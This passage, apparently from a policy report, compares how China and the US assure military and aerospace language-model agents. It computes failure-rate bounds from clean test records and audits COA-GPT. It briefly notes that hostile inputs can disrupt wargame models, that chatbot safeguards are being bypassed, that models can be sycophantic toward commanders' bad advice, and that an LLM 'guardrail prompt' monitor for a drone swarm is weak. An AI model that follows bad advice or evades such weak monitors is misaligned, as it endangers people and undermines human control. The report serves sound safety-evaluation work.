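### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the team did search its records and found no serious error. The proof this offers depends on the number of trials. If each use fails with probability *p*, and the uses are independent, then:

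chance of *n* uses without a failure = (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

A large *p* makes a long clean record unlikely. To find the largest *p* that is still believable at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5% and take logarithms:

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

If the true failure rate were higher than this, a clean record of that length would occur less than 5% of the time. The approximation is poor for very small samples. For five trials it gives 60%, while the exact formula gives 45%.

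To support a target of one failure in a thousand uses, a team needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7 ÷ *n*, where *n* is the number of trials, so the team needs about 4,700 trials in total.

Wang and colleagues' win rates on the main map are consistent with 300 games. On the other three maps, each side's win rate is a multiple of 1/75, which is consistent with 75 games per side, or 450 more games across the three maps. Both counts are inferences from the percentages.

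| Games counted | *n* | Highest believable failure rate | Compared with one in a thousand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main map | 300 | 1% | 10 times too high |
| All four maps | 750 | 0.4% | 4 times too high |

An error that occurs on average once in a thousand games has a 74% chance of not appearing in 300. These bounds are also optimistic, because the games share four maps and a handful of opponents, and the memory carries lessons from one game to the next. The 750 games therefore provide less evidence than 750 independent trials would.

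### The same audit of an American agent

The closest American match is a planning assistant from the US Army Research Laboratory. In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) describe how a commander gives the assistant a mission, a map and a list of forces, and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo drafts plans within seconds. They tested the assistant in a version of the computer game StarCraft II modified to resemble a land battle. The laboratory has since taken COA-GPT to an exercise in California, so there may now be better evidence than the 2024 paper contains.

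| The assessor asks for | The paper supplies | Missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intended use | Drafting plans for a commander to review and approve | Limits on where the tool should not be used |
| Hazard analysis | Nothing | Harmful outputs, and how bad each would be |
| Data control | Exact model versions and the main prompts | GPT-4's training data |
| Performance evidence | 50 simulations per version, and 15 games by a human expert | A count of invalid orders, and a comparison with a planning staff |
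| Robustness | Tests with and without a picture of the battlefield | False reports, other scenarios, and an enemy that adapts |
| Human oversight | Two rounds of feedback, the same each time | Commanders who are free to give bad advice |
| Runtime limits | A short list of permitted commands | A separate safety check on each order |
| Independent review | A presentation at a NATO symposium | Outside testers |
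| Incident reporting | Nothing | A log of errors |

The American paper is stronger on transparency. It names the exact model and prints the instructions, so a reader can find mistakes in them. The sample plan that shows the model how to write its answer contains a command that isn't on the permitted list, and it gives one unit an order that carries another unit's number. The model may have ignored these mistakes, but Goecks and Waytowich don't report how often the model wrote an order that the game could not use.

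The Chinese paper is stronger in the variety of its tests. Wang's agent faced several opponents on four maps, while COA-GPT faced one scripted enemy that held fixed positions and flew a fixed patrol. Goecks and Waytowich acknowledge that this enemy is simplistic and plan a more realistic one.

The evidence on human oversight is weaker than it looks. The researchers wrote two sentences of human feedback in advance and used them every time. Scores rose after each round, so the assistant can follow good advice. The test doesn't show how it would respond to bad advice, the danger *PLA Daily* raised in its article on sycophancy.

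Even with feedback, the best version scored 3.4% below the human expert on average, and COA-GPT lost more of its own forces than the other methods. The scoring rules partly hide those losses. A plan gains 10 points for each enemy unit destroyed and loses 10 for each friendly unit destroyed, so a one-for-one trade leaves the score unchanged. *WARBENCH* criticises this kind of scoring because it can reward attrition.

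The effective number of trials is also smaller than it seems. Each version produced five plans, and the researchers ran each plan ten times, but the game is mostly deterministic, so repeating a plan adds little evidence. If 50 independent runs had produced no serious errors, the true error rate could still be about 6%. If only the five plans count as independent trials, it could be as high as 45%. On this measure, the American paper offers weaker evidence than the Chinese one, though neither comes near to showing an error rate as low as one in a thousand.

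Two American spacecraft papers show how much a result depends on what the team counts as a trial. Jain and Linares ran each of their ten retrained docking controllers from 128 starting points, and none entered the forbidden zone.

| What counts as a trial | *n* | Highest believable failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A retrained controller | 10 | 26% |
| A starting point | 128 | 2.3% |
| A simulated flight | 1,280 | 0.23% |

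The top row is the relevant one for someone who plans to retrain the controller. The bottom row is calculated as if all the flights were independent, although the ten copies were trained in the same way. Even with that assumption, the result misses the target by more than a factor of two.

Carrasco and colleagues report failure rates of 0.00% for several language models that fly a simulated spacecraft, but don't give the number of runs. Another of their rates, 9.09%, matches one failure in 11. If the 0.00% rates also came from 11 flights each, the true failure rate could be as high as 24%. But they also report rates of 0.1% and 0.2%, which require at least several hundred trials, so some of the percentages may count the model's answers instead of its flights. Readers need to know the number of trials before they can draw any conclusion from a 0% failure rate.

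### The claim that China neglects safety here

The best evidence for this claim comes from Chinese experts. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a study of Chinese defence journals, finds that these experts seem worried about weak military standards, testing and evaluation in the PLA. Its author, Sam Bresnick, adds in a podcast, *What China Thinks of Military AI with Sam Bresnick* (McBrien, Bresnick and Patja, 2024), that some articles describe PLA data that exists only on paper, is mislabelled or never reaches other units. An agent built on such data would have the same problems. The published papers also include little about protecting civilians and few tests of their own safeguards.

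Bresnick's research also provides some of the best evidence against the claim. American officials and company staff had told Bresnick that China would cut corners on testing to catch up, but when asked for their reasons, they offered no official document or authoritative study in support. Bresnick then read about 130 Chinese articles, mostly from journals run by the PLA or the defence industry, and found repeated concern about AI that people can't explain, predict or control, as well as worries about hacking and about accidents that escalate into war.

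These articles appeared between January 2020 and December 2022, and ChatGPT came out only a month before that period ended, so they are good evidence of attitudes to military AI in general but almost none about language model agents. Writing about a risk also takes much less work than testing for it.

More recent work fills part of the gap. In *Large Language Models in Wargaming*, Chen and Chu (2024) tested language models in a commercial wargame and found that misleading or hostile inputs could disrupt them. Chen and Chu, who both work at a research centre for China's aviation industry, still think the models can improve results, but they call for protective measures before anyone relies on them. *WGSR-Bench* also acknowledges limits, concluding from its tests of a Chinese model that strategic reasoning is still at an early stage.

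Chinese specialists also follow foreign safety research. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, a newsletter's account of a Chinese report on AI risks, notes that the report cites a German security centre's work on bypassing chatbots' safeguards. The report's four authors come from state-linked bodies, including the Ministry of Public Security. On the military side, a policy brief by Yuan (2026) covers a Chinese debate about the risks and benefits of bringing AI into nuclear forces.

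"Neglects" is therefore too strong a word for the published research, which is roughly as careful as comparable American work and sometimes more careful. It is still fair to make the narrower criticism that China has published no evidence that the PLA adequately tests its language model agents before using them. Secrecy could explain this, but readers have no reason to assume that good tests exist.

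### The claim that Western assurance already covers such agents

Western rules apply to these agents, at least on paper, through the failure targets for airliners and Britain's JSP 936. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers testing during development, before operational trials with troops. Some military bodies also experiment with AI before they adopt it. According to the NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025), the centre held its first AI-enabled wargame experiment in November 2025, partly to work out what has to be in place before it uses AI in training and planning.

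That experiment also counts against the claim, since a body still working out its prerequisites doesn't yet have them. The Pentagon's test office acknowledges the same problem on its web page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, which describes the necessary methods and tools as "still emerging" and says comprehensive testing has become difficult for many AI systems. CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* calls defence benchmarking "thin", because most benchmarks measure commercial or academic performance and not, for example, how a model behaves in a crisis.

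Independent researchers have tried to supply their own tests. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* examines legal risk in simulated conflicts. It uses models from OpenAI, Google and Meta because all three companies had Pentagon contracts. The study tests the public versions and doesn't claim to prove how a military version would behave.

Newer designs fall further short of what Western assurance requires. *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (2026) describes an agent that flies a group of drones from take-off to the end of the mission without human intervention. Its safeguard is a second agent that monitors the flight and sends the language model "guardrail prompts". A civil assessor would give this safeguard much less credit than a conventional monitor, because it works only if the model interprets the prompts correctly and acts on them.

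So the claim is wrong if "covers" means that an accepted method exists for showing that such an agent is safe. Without such a method, an applicant who can't produce evidence that the agent is safe in a critical role on an airliner doesn't get approval, but a military commander or official can weigh the same lack of evidence against an operational need and go ahead. A paper published by the Australian Army Research Centre favours a stricter limit. It describes language models as relatively safe for summarising, querying and translating, but recommends against using them for autonomous decisions or tasks that need a high level of trust.

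### Direct comparisons of the two countries

No published study seems to compare how China and a Western country assure language model agents in aerospace or defence, though a more thorough search might find one. Bresnick reported what Chinese experts think, without trying to settle which country is ahead. Many of them believe China is behind the United States, just as many Americans fear that China is catching up.

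The closest thing to a shared standard is CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024). American, Chinese, Indian and European experts spent nearly two years agreeing on 22 practices for testing military AI. One is to pay special attention to language models, including the effects of fine-tuning and retrieval. Others are to search for hazards before a system moves to a new setting and to explain how testers will validate their simulations.

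The talks were unofficial, so the list binds no government and doesn't show that either country follows it. It is still useful for judging papers from both countries, because neither side can dismiss it as the other's standard. Its wording also shows that practice is weakest in investigating serious incidents, where the experts ask governments only to "consider" setting standards.

Researchers have compared Chinese and American base models directly, which is much easier. In the drone tests of *α³-Bench*, China's Qwen3-Max and two American models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4.1-mini, all achieved full marks for reliability. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview and China's DeepSeek-v3.2 failed to produce a usable answer most often, at 48% and 34% respectively. A model's nationality was a poor guide to its performance. Even when a base model scores well, the assessor still has to fill in every row of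 the table for the agent.
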